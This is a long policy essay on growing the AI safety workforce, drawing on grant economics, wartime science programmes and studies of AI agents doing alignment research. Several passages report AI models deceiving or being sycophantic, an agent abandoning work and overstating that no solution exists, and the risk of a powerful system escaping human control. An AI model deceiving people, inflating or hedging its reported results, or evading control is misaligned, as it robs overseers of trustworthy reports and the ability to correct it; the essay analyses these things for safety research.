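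Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how much research such spending produces may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, a programme that appeared to buy 100 units of research would have bought 67 to 77.

The arithmetic is similar for a small field. Suppose funders increase the total salary budget for AI safety by 50%, and competition for staff raises average pay by 20%. The field then gains only 25% more people. How much of the new money goes to higher pay would depend on the type of job. There are hundreds of thousands of AI engineers, so a few hundred extra evaluation posts would barely affect their pay. Experienced alignment researchers are so scarce that two nonprofits with new money could easily spend much of it hiring from each other.

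Goolsbee also warns that public research spending crowds out private research, because companies without government money have to pay the higher wages too. This could be an advantage for AI safety, since capabilities work would slow a little if safety organisations made engineers more expensive for frontier developers. But the effect would be tiny, because safety organisations employ so few people and the developers already pay more. The higher wages would affect universities and small charities most.

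### What happened when the NIH budget doubled?

Between 1998 and 2003 the US government doubled the NIH's budget, from about $14 billion to about $27 billion a year. Universities built laboratories and hired young researchers, often on salaries that depended on winning grants. After 2003 the budget rose more slowly than prices while more scientists competed for it, and the share of applications that won funding fell sharply.

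The results were disappointing even before the slowdown. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the doubling did not produce a dramatic increase in high-quality research and worsened existing problems, particularly for younger researchers. The economists Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) also found, in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, that the rapid rise and subsequent slowdown caused serious problems in the job market for researchers. They thought poor career prospects were likely to deter many young people from science altogether.

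When a field stops growing, young people suffer most because their jobs come from growth. Take a field of 2,000 people in which 10% leave each year. If it is growing by 40% a year, it has 1,000 openings, 800 of them new posts. If growth stops, openings fall by 80%, to the 200 vacancies from departures. If the field had been growing by 20%, openings would fall from 600 to 200. Established staff keep their jobs in both cases, but fellows who started training during the boom find very few posts.

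AI safety faces the same danger. A few large donors supply much of its money, and some of their wealth depends on the value of AI companies. If AI shares crashed in 2028, donations could fall just as the largest groups of fellows finished training.

Freeman and Van Reenen think steady increases work much better than sudden ones, according to a summary of their study by SSTI, a US nonprofit that promotes innovation. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years might still reasonably accept a glut of researchers in 2031 in return for more research now. Funders can reduce the harm at little cost by setting aside several years' salary for each new post when they create it and telling recruits how long the money will last.

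Freeman and Van Reenen also recommend favouring younger researchers over equally competent older ones, because grant recipients learn as well as produce research, and younger ones have more years to use what they learn. This applies less well to AI safety. If most of the important work has to happen in the next few years, having thirty years left in a career matters much less, and researchers who can already supervise others become more valuable.

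### Soviet weapons scientists

The largest deliberate attempt to move scientists out of dangerous work began after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Tens of thousands of weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which opened in Moscow in 1994. It paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, usually part time while they kept their jobs at their institutes.

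Over about two decades, more than 70,000 scientists and technical staff took part in ISTC projects. The projects cost more than $800 million in total, or about $11,000 to $12,000 per participant. The cost was low because many participants were hardly being paid in their existing jobs, and because they did not have to move or give up those jobs.

It is much less clear how many stayed in civilian research. No study seems to have followed ISTC recipients for years and compared them with similar scientists who received nothing. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and scientists with Western grants were significantly less willing. This suggests that the grants reduced the immediate risk of scientists going to work for such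 countries, though a survey answer is a weak guide to what someone would do if offered a job.

Better evidence comes from a programme for Soviet scientists in general. The financier George Soros funded emergency grants of about $500 each for more than 28,000 of them, with eligibility based partly on how many papers they had published. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) compared scientists just above the publication threshold with those just below it. For scientists near the threshold, the grants more than doubled publications and made them more likely to stay in research. However, the grants did not require anyone to change field.

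Participant numbers can also overstate how many of the intended scientists a programme reached. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed a related Department of Energy programme and found that more than half of the scientists on the projects it examined had never claimed any weapons experience. An AI programme that paid capabilities researchers to change fields could have the same problem if it didn't check applicants' past work.

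In 1990s Russia, the former Soviet institutes could not pay their scientists, so a small grant was the best offer available. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, pay their engineers more each year, and an engineer who leaves may give up millions of dollars in shares. If AI investment collapsed and the companies laid off thousands of people, the Russian case would become a much better guide to what recruitment costs, and funders with money ready could recruit cheaply.

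### The UK Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025, a fund intended to bring scientists from other fields into AI safety. Its call for proposals says that the problem needs researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, on 20 February 2026. About £27 million was available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

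The government was then planning a second round, but it does not seem to have opened. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average was £450,000, or roughly $600,000. This is about 15% of the $4 million that Myers estimated for a 30% change of topic. The gap suggests that most recipients were already close to the subject or are giving it only part of their time. It doesn't show that the grants were too small, because the fund needed only 60 willing teams worldwide.

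Some researchers come from other disciplines. CIFAR's *Four new Canadian research projects join the UK-led international AI Alignment Project* describes four projects that draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics. Each receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. One year is very little time for someone who also has to learn a new subject.

Longer grants might attract bolder proposals, but perhaps only from people with secure jobs. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered US academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not other participants. Both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed, which has both benefits and drawbacks in a field where people want results quickly.

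The Alignment Project also offers recipients computing power and regular contact with the institute's alignment researchers. The contact may matter more than its cost suggests, because having one referee in the new discipline seems to help PhD applicants a lot.

The institute could learn a lot from this first round at little expense. It could publish how many recipients were new to alignment, and track the applicants who narrowly missed a grant to see how many entered the field anyway. The most important check would be in about 2031, when the effect of a typical NIH grant would have faded. Without further rounds, some recipients may return to their old subjects well before then.

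### A near switch and a far one

A worked example shows how much the distance between fields affects the cost of a switch. The near switch is a machine learning engineer moving to model evaluation, and the far one is a molecular biologist moving to alignment research. All the numbers in the first table are guesses.

| Assumption | Near switch | Far switch |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of employment | $400,000 | $200,000 |
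| Time to full productivity | 4 months | 24 months |
| Average productivity until then | 50% | 25% |
| Supervision until then | 2 hours a week | 3 hours a week |
| Chance of staying for the whole period | 80% | 50% |
| When the others leave | After 1 year | After 2 years |

A "useful year" is a year of work at full productivity. Over five years, a biologist who stays provides 3.5 useful years and one who leaves after two years provides 0.5, so the average is two useful years. The average cost per biologist, including supervision at $300 an hour, is about $794,000, or just under $400,000 per useful year.

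| Result | Near switch | Far switch |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per useful year, over five years | $420,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost per useful year, over three years | $430,000 | $590,000 |
| Supervision per useful year, over five years | 9 hours | 156 hours |
| Supervision per useful year, over three years | 14 hours | 312 hours |

Over five years the two switches cost about the same, because the biologist's lower pay offsets the long training. This result is sensitive to assumptions about pay and retention. If competition doubled the biologist's pay, the cost would rise to about $750,000 per useful year, while careful selection that raised the chance of staying to 80% would lower it to about $340,000. None of these figures includes a pivot penalty, so they assume that the biologist's work eventually becomes as good as anyone else's.

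The difference in supervision is much bigger than the difference in money. The biologist needs about 17 times as much of a senior researcher's time per useful year over five years, and more than 20 times as much over three. Experienced supervisors are already scarce, so a programme that relied on scientists switching from distant fields would run out of supervisors long before it ran out of money.

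A funder who expects dangerous AI within three years should therefore recruit mainly from nearby fields. Switches from distant fields make more sense when existing approaches to a problem have stalled and different training might help. They would also be easier if a whole research group moved together, as *Industrializing a small field* proposes. The group's leader could keep supervising its students, and one alignment researcher could advise the leader instead of training six beginners separately. Myers's $4 million may be a realistic budget for moving a whole group.

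## What do the Manhattan Project, Apollo and similar programmes show?

The US government has several times gathered thousands of researchers within a few years. It succeeded when it had a specific goal, when scientists already understood the basic principles, and when universities and companies were willing to lend it their staff. Testing AI models and protecting them from theft largely meet the first two conditions. Aligning superintelligence meets neither, so a large programme could spend billions on it without making much progress.

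### How Vannevar Bush recruited physicists

In June 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the Second World War, the engineer Vannevar Bush gave President Roosevelt a proposal to put scientists to work on military problems. Roosevelt formally created a committee to do this about two weeks later. It started with eight members, and in 1941 it became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The Manhattan Project grew out of OSRD. People who call for a new Manhattan Project tend to overlook this agency, according to LSE's *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023).

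OSRD had about 1,500 staff at its peak, but tens of thousands of scientists worked on its projects. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) explains that OSRD paid universities and companies to do the research instead of doing it in government laboratories. Bush's committee included the presidents of MIT and Harvard and the head of Bell Labs, and they began by recruiting leading scientists they knew. They also surveyed universities' laboratories, staff and current research to find groups that could start on a problem with the fewest new people and the least new equipment. By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, OSRD's research had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists.

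OSRD's contracts were quick and flexible. Reviewers could approve a project within a week, and scientists usually started work weeks or months before anyone signed the final contract. A contract might last six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. It stated the problem in general terms and left the method to the researchers. By contrast, IFP reports that American scientists now wait up to 20 months for a grant, and that project leaders spend almost half their research time on grant paperwork.

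Companies were harder to persuade. OSRD's first contract let the government decide who owned any invention, and several companies refused to sign it. They would have had to put their best people on the government's problems without profit, and might then have lost the rights to technology they had spent years developing. OSRD instead offered most companies the first claim on patents, in return for a free licence for military use.

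The war itself was a major reason scientists agreed to join. The United States conscripted more than ten million men, so nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform. OSRD had an office that handled draft deferments, and a young physicist who turned down war research might have been drafted. Gross and Sampat warn that some of their evidence comes from people who ran OSRD and had their own policy aims, so the recruiting may have been less smooth than these accounts suggest.

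### The MIT Radiation Laboratory

OSRD's largest programme was radar. In autumn 1940 British scientists brought the cavity magnetron to the United States, a device whose powerful microwaves made much better radar possible. MIT opened its Radiation Laboratory that November with about 20 scientists, and at its peak the laboratory had about 4,000 staff. Even if reaching that peak took five years, the laboratory grew by an average of nearly 190% a year, well above the 115% needed for a tenfold increase in AI safety researchers over three years.

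The laboratory could grow this fast because it mostly hired physicists and electrical engineers, from professors to recent graduates, who already knew the relevant science. The 4,000 presumably also included many technicians and office staff. Newcomers could soon see whether their work was any good, because the laboratory was testing radar sets on MIT's roofs within two months. A physicist who switched to alignment research today might wait a year to find out whether an idea was useful, and experts might still disagree.

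Some people thought the laboratory was getting too large and proposed dividing its work among several universities. OSRD decided that this would make the laboratory less efficient and cause coordination and security problems. But because the work on jamming enemy radar had different aims and security needs, OSRD moved it to Harvard, where a separate laboratory grew to about 800 people. AI safety includes many largely unrelated questions, so a single giant laboratory would probably suit it less well than it suited radar.

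### Scientists and builders on the Manhattan Project

OSRD also ran the early research on the atomic bomb. At first its leaders disagreed about whether the work was worth the money, so they asked a group of physicists who were not deeply involved in it to review it. The group recommended a much stronger effort but warned that useful results would probably take years. By 1942 OSRD was supporting five ways of making material for a bomb, because nobody knew which would work on a large scale. It dropped two of them in 1943, and the Army took over the research that May.

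By then OSRD had committed about $19 million to fission research, roughly 1% of the Manhattan Project's total cost of $2 billion. Most of the money and staff went into building and running factories after scientists had shown that a chain reaction was possible. Alignment research today is closer to the early stage, when a few dozen contracts were enough to find out what might work.

The Manhattan Project's contractors had 125,310 employees at the peak in June 1944, according to an official personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb during the war, nearly four times the peak, because so many left and were replaced. At Hanford, which made plutonium, an average of 20% of the construction workers left each month. At that rate, a site with 1,000 posts has to hire 2,400 people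 a year to stay the same size. Most of the project's workers did not know what they were helping to make, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*.

Wellerstein puts the staff of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, at a couple of thousand at most, which is less than 2% of the total on his graph, though the graph leaves out soldiers with technical training whom the Army assigned there. Planners first thought the laboratory would need 30 scientists, and then ordered temporary housing for about 300 people, according to the Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. Even experts badly underestimated how many staff they would need, which is a reason to distrust any precise staffing target for AI safety.

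The records are also incomplete. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973) says that early staff made many arrangements orally and destroyed some data to protect the secret.

The Army's recruiters had powers that no AI safety funder has. According to the Manhattan District's official personnel history, which excludes Los Alamos, the project had the highest priority for scarce labour. The government made other employers release machinists and toolmakers, even when those employers were doing urgent war work. A worker who quit while the project still needed him could, at least in theory, be unable to get another job for sixty days.

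Scientists still had bargaining power. Most joined through university or company contracts, or were released by their employers. Researchers on university contracts probably got the biggest pay rises on the project, partly to match what scientists earned in industry. Many asked for more than the Army thought justified, and the Army paid because the project could not succeed without them. If the wartime government could not get top scientists cheaply, a civilian AI safety programme is unlikely to.

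### Two searches for a drug

OSRD ran two penicillin programmes at the same time and for the same customer, which makes them useful to compare. One aimed to grow much more natural penicillin. Monthly output rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945.

The other programme aimed to make penicillin synthetically. OSRD brought in nine companies, two universities and a government department, and some scientists promised results within months. But the chemistry was harder than they expected, and the programme closed once natural penicillin was plentiful. It may have slowed the successful programme, because companies hesitated to build plants that synthetic penicillin could make obsolete. Both programmes had a clear goal and an urgent need, but natural penicillin was a known substance that companies had to learn to produce in bulk, while the synthetic programme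 first had to work out the molecule's structure.

The search for a malaria drug was easier to divide. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds on animals and 80 on people. One of them, chloroquine, became a major treatment after the war. But it came too late for the troops, who used atabrine, which was already on sale before the war.

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) used data on all the inventions OSRD funded and found that the programme helped create technology clusters across the United States. High-tech start-ups and jobs also increased, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Wartime research also seems to have trained a generation of research managers, which AI safety lacks. However, a cluster of AI companies and universities would help capabilities work too.

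### Apollo's contractors

In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home safely before the end of the decade. NASA already had thousands of engineers. It had started in 1958 with the staff of an older aeronautics agency, and in 1960 it took over the Army rocket team led by Wernher von Braun. It also hired about thirty engineers from Avro Canada after the Canadian government cancelled the fighter they had been designing.

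NASA's civil service staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, according to the agency's own histories. Over roughly the same period, the number of people working for its contractors rose more than tenfold. These figures cover all of NASA's programmes, and they don't show what share of the contractors' employees were scientists or engineers.

| Group | Early size | Peak size | Who is included |
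|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Radiation Laboratory | About 20 (November 1940) | About 4,000 | All staff |
| Manhattan Project | Almost none (late 1942) | 125,310 (June 1944) | Contractors' employees, mostly builders and plant workers |
| Los Alamos | 30 scientists (first plan) | About 2,000 | Contractors' employees, without soldiers |
| NASA staff | About 10,000 (1960) | About 36,000 (1966) | All civil servants |
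| NASA contractors | 36,500 (1960) | 376,700 (1965) | Factory workers as well as engineers |

NASA's own staff grew by about 24% a year, partly by taking over the Army team. That is only slightly faster than technical AI safety has been growing. The contractors' staff grew by about 60% a year, because aircraft and electronics companies already had managers and NASA did not have to train a supervisor for every new team.

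AI safety funders could partly get around their shortage of mentors in the same way. If a government testing body hired a computer security firm to attack a new model, the firm would send a team that already had a leader. But the testing body would still need people who could specify the work and recognise a bad result, as NASA's engineers could. Both tasks are much easier for a security test than for alignment research.

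Contractor employment began to fall after 1965, before the Moon landing, and by 1970 it was less than half its peak. NASA also cancelled three planned landings. Many engineers who had trained for the programme while it was growing had to compete for fewer jobs as it shrank, much as NIH-funded scientists did after 2003.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years, for about $3 billion. It finished two years early. Public agencies and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, funded laboratories that hired and trained their own staff, and nobody had to join. Some biologists opposed the project at first because they feared it would take money from smaller laboratories. There seems to be no official yearly count of its staff, so we can't say how quickly the workforce grew.

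By 1998, about halfway through the schedule, the laboratories had finished less than a tenth of the sequence. Then the company Celera announced that it would finish first, and much faster sequencing machines became available. The public project published a draft in 2001. Competition and better machines probably sped the project up more than extra staff did.

The project shows that a large programme can succeed without a war or compulsion, although its task was unusually clear and easy to divide.

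### The scientists who refused Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. The government spent about $30 billion on it over ten years without deploying the missile shield Reagan had described.

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) had money, a single customer and the president's support, but no agreed goal. Officials first aimed to protect the whole country, then to stop part of a Soviet attack, and later to stop a small or accidental one. The science was also uncertain. In 1987 an expert panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work for missile defence.

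There was also no realistic way to test the whole system before a nuclear war. David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985 because he thought nobody could trust the software. AI safety has a similar difficulty, since researchers cannot safely rehearse the moment when a very powerful system first gets a real chance to escape human control.

Many scientists refused to take part in SDI. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. By May 1986 about 6,500 academics and graduate students had signed, including more than half the faculty at twenty leading physics departments. Forty-five years earlier, most of the country's top physicists had worked for OSRD. The responses probably differed because the earlier physicists believed in the war against Germany and Japan, while many in the 1980s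 thought SDI would not work or would worsen the arms race.

The boycott did not stop SDI, which spent most of its money at companies and government laboratories and still received plenty of proposals from universities. A boycott might do more damage to a national AI project. If the project trained more powerful models than companies do, some of the safety researchers it most needed would probably refuse to join, and few people could replace them.

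### Which conditions hold for AI safety?

The table compares AI safety with four of these cases. The judgments are rough, especially for AI safety, where they often depend on the task.

| Condition | Radar and the bomb | Apollo | Human genome | SDI | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: people agree that thieves should not get a model's weights, but not on what would count as solving alignment |
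| Known science | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | No | Partly: mostly for testing and security, but not for supervising superintelligence |
| One dominant buyer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No: companies, charities and several governments pay for separate work |
| People without better offers | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly: many academics and fellows, but few engineers at frontier developers |
| Public authority | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Limited: some laws require reports and audits, but no agency can direct the research |
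| A test of success | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: tests can find a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model has none |

An agreed goal, known science and a test of success seem to matter more than a dominant buyer. The Human Genome Project succeeded without a dominant buyer, while SDI had one and still fell short of its aim. Synthetic penicillin suggests that a goal and a test are not enough if the science is missing. Five or six famous programmes are too few to prove this, and we chose the conditions already knowing the results.

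If this pattern holds, a government could run a large programme for testing, security and defences against misuse. For alignment, it would do better to fund many approaches on a modest scale and expand the ones that worked, as OSRD did with fission.

### Hammond's Manhattan Project for AI safety

Samuel Hammond called for a government project on the wartime model in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). It would have five functions:

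- bring the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on shared safety rules
- build secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks
- compel the companies to collaborate on safety research, and to train and test risky models in those centres
- let academics and other outside scientists study the inside of large models
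- give the government its own platform for training AI models.

Companies could continue low-risk work as before. They would have to disclose medium-risk projects and accept outside audits, and could do the riskiest training only in the government's centres. Hammond also wanted the centres to employ many people in interpretability, which he described as labour-intensive.

Critics of a state project worry that it would speed up dangerous AI. Hammond's version explicitly includes building more powerful models than companies would find worthwhile, which he argues is the only way to learn about their dangers years in advance. He concedes that the project might create a superintelligence nobody can control, but says he would rather find that out under controlled conditions. If alignment turned out to be that hard, he says, the project might at least produce solid evidence for shutting down AI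 development.

This reply depends on the controls working, and OpenAI's failed in the Hugging Face attack. A centre with no outside connections would be harder to escape from, but its staff could still make mistakes, and spies would have a strong reason to target it. Hammond's plan makes more sense if the centres mainly test models that companies have already trained. That would provide less of the early warning he wants, but would avoid creating the danger he is trying to study.

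The plan's financial assumptions are also out of date. Hammond compared the Manhattan Project's cost, about $24 billion in today's money, with the cost of training GPT-4, at most $200 million. A government could easily have outspent the companies then, but new AI laboratories alone have since raised $23 billion in two years.

### Could a state project hire the people it needs?

A new federal laboratory would compete with AI companies for the same researchers, with the disadvantages in pay and shares that nonprofits already face. Hammond proposes compelling the companies to cooperate. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests the Defense Production Act as a possible legal basis. The Act allows the president to make companies accept contracts that are necessary for national defence. Lawyers disagree about how far this power extends, and it would not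 stop an individual engineer from resigning.

A less forceful option would be to use contracts, as OSRD did. The government could pay Anthropic or Google to put fifty engineers on a safety problem of its choice. The engineers would keep their employer, salary and shares. At $1 million a year each, including computing power, they would cost $50 million, half of what one congressional draft would give CAISI.

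The companies would probably bargain hard, as they did in 1940. They might also send their weaker engineers or steer the work towards something they could sell. A contract could reduce both problems by naming the senior researchers and requiring publication of results that other developers could use. Such contracts would not suit audits, because a company's own employees should not judge whether it is safe.

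### Keeping a safety project from becoming a race

A project that starts with safety could turn into a race to build powerful AI first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should create a central project, but warns that a careless one could harm national security more than leaving development to companies would.

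Her proposed safeguards include a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to stop the training of a new model. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. The project would also keep assessing how hard alignment is, so that it could change course if it was off track.

That last idea partly addresses the objection that alignment has no agreed goal. Nobody can yet specify a finished solution, but a project can aim to find out whether current methods will work on more capable systems. OSRD's review of fission was similar, and it cost very little compared with the Manhattan Project that followed.

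The Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to stop a large programme. The United States began work on the bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first, but the project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience after it became clear there was no German bomb. People who have given years to a project don't easily accept that the original reason for it has gone. A board with the power to stop AI training would therefore need members whose careers did not depend on the project continuing.

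An international project would reduce the pressure to race but would take longer to arrange. The United States and Britain exchanged radar research within months because they had a common enemy, and the genome laboratories could share data because the results threatened nobody. Neither condition holds for AI developers in the United States and China. Hammond would therefore begin with American rules. He points out that the idea for the International Atomic Energy Agency came from a 1946 American report that grew out of the Manhattan Project.

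### Approaching whole research groups

*Industrializing a small field*, the August 2026 essay, argues that funders should approach researchers directly and uses Bush as its example. The essay looks at research on verifying AI agreements, which means checking that a company or country is keeping a promise, such as not training a model above a certain size. This research borrows a cryptographic framework by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell for dealing with parties who will cheat if they think they won't be caught. The essay reports finding no public sign that an AI safety funder had offered Aumann and Lindell money to continue.

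A funder may have approached them privately, and they may have had better things to do. But the missed opportunity seems plausible, because the essay finds only one grant from the UK's Alignment Project that explicitly covers verification. A funder could copy Bush's survey cheaply by having two people spend three months listing the research groups closest to each safety problem and then visit the best fifty.

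The comparison with Bush has limits. He could offer physicists a part in a war they wanted to win, and their universities wanted to help. A cryptographer in 2026 has students halfway through their degrees and may think fears about AI are exaggerated. A six-month contract like OSRD's would not be enough, so the offer would probably have to cover several years and the students' salaries.

### The Institute for Progress's plan

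IFP's collection *The Launch Sequence* proposes a set of separate projects rather than one overall goal. Many would build defences before dangerous AI abilities become widespread. For example, AI could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers use them. IFP also suggests preparing for work that is still too expensive, such as proving mathematically that the software in power stations and other infrastructure is secure. Governments could fix their slow purchasing rules now and start the work when AI makes it affordable.

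IFP cites the Manhattan Project mainly as an example of a government restricting a dangerous technology. Its other precedents are the Human Genome Project, whose public data helped prevent broad patents on genes, and the US programme that produced a COVID-19 vaccine in nine months. Together, its proposals look more like OSRD than Los Alamos, because each project can have its own staff and test of success, and the others can still succeed if one fails.

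The plan's weakness is that defences against hackers and engineered viruses are easier to specify than alignment. A government could complete all of them and still not know how to control a superintelligence. But IFP's projects could employ security engineers, biologists and software companies who would be of little use in alignment research, so the projects need not compete with that research for scarce supervisors.

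Verification may be the best place to try a larger programme. Its aim is fairly clear, since a good method should catch anyone who secretly trains a forbidden model. One team could try to cheat while another tried to catch it, much as the Harvard laboratory worked on jamming radar while MIT worked on improving radar. Governments would be the main customers, and many of the relevant cryptographers and chip engineers have no shares in a frontier developer to lose. Twenty groups of ten people would add 200 researchers, a third of McAleese's count of the technical field, and most would already have a supervisor.

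## Could AI systems do the work instead of recruits?

AI agents can already do some safety research faster and more cheaply than people when a reliable test quickly shows whether an idea worked. They do much worse on open-ended questions, where someone has to judge which results matter. Over the next few years, automation seems more likely to change the kind of people the field needs than to remove the need for them.

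### A few people directing many agents

Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of researchers is holding alignment back, because the field has far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. If agents could pursue those ideas, a small group could direct thousands of agents, and a mobilisation would need computing power more than recruits. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a possible future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the lower ratio, the roughly 600 technical researchers in McAleese's count would do the work of 60,000.

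Computing power is also quicker to obtain than supervisors. A funder can rent chips within weeks, but under the mentoring model described earlier, nobody who starts training now can supervise others before late 2029.

### Ten failures with a clear score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small AI models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and obeying harmful requests disguised as harmless ones. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. It could read the other agents' results before trying again. Methods that made the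 model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions did not count.

Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten behaviours. Their best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

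For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test an idea and improve it. The agents had about 150 scored attempts at each behaviour, and the best of 150 noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%, but the best agent method was only 20% better than the best human idea. A fairer test would also give researchers 150 attempts, which would take 75 hours of training time.

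The cost difference is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of chips for its experiments, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At $4 an hour, METR's top salary of $503,000 would pay to run 14 agents day and night for a year.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so agents may not need an expert to tell them where to start on this kind of problem. But people had chosen the benchmarks, and all the agents began with a review of published research.

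The agents also tended to use the same approach. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique. A thousand copies of the same model may therefore add few different approaches, and having different approaches matters most when nobody knows what will work.

### Can a model align its successor?

The same team then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten behaviours in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best needed only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

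This impressive result is weak evidence that AI systems can align much stronger successors. The two models differed by only two points on a general capability index (156 and 158), and the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also tuned its solutions using the same type of audit that produced the final score, and that audit covered only the ten chosen behaviours.

### Two questions without a score

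*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that they could not look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate credit for chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

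The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the authors rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty cloud machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents did badly once those ideas ran into problems. In the second project, the agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued in its paper that no good detector could exist. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

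The agents could also ask AI reviewers for comments, and the reviewers found many of the flaws that the authors later criticised. The research needed to be redesigned, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the second question, although it did spend the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

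Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, as they acknowledge. The team could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had restricted the model's ability to do frontier AI research. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the results may understate what agents can do now.

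### Tasks with and without a good test

The kind of task probably explains the different results, since both experiments used the same model, Opus 4.8. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where experts can reliably agree on the right answer, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as deciding whether a photo contains a bus. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those where human judgment is systematically wrong.

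The last column of the table is a rough judgment.

| Task | Test of success | Need for people |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce a known bad behaviour | Benchmark scores, often within an hour | Low, once a good benchmark exists |
| Reproduce a published experiment | Comparison with the published result | Low |
| Break into a secured computer system | The attack works or fails | Moderate: someone must set limits and decide what to fix |
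| Choose a research question | What the research leads to, perhaps years later | High |
| Predict whether a model that behaves well in tests will do so after release | No safe direct test | High |

Agents have improved quickly on tasks near the top of the table. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the results in a benchmark of published research, and that fifteen months later they had almost mastered the benchmark.

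Someone also has to create the tests. Chen and colleagues point out that agents cannot improve a score for a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and agents would lose much of their advantage in studying these. One chip can run 48 half-hour experiments in a day, but only about two three-day experiments in a week.

### How much research does Claude already lead?

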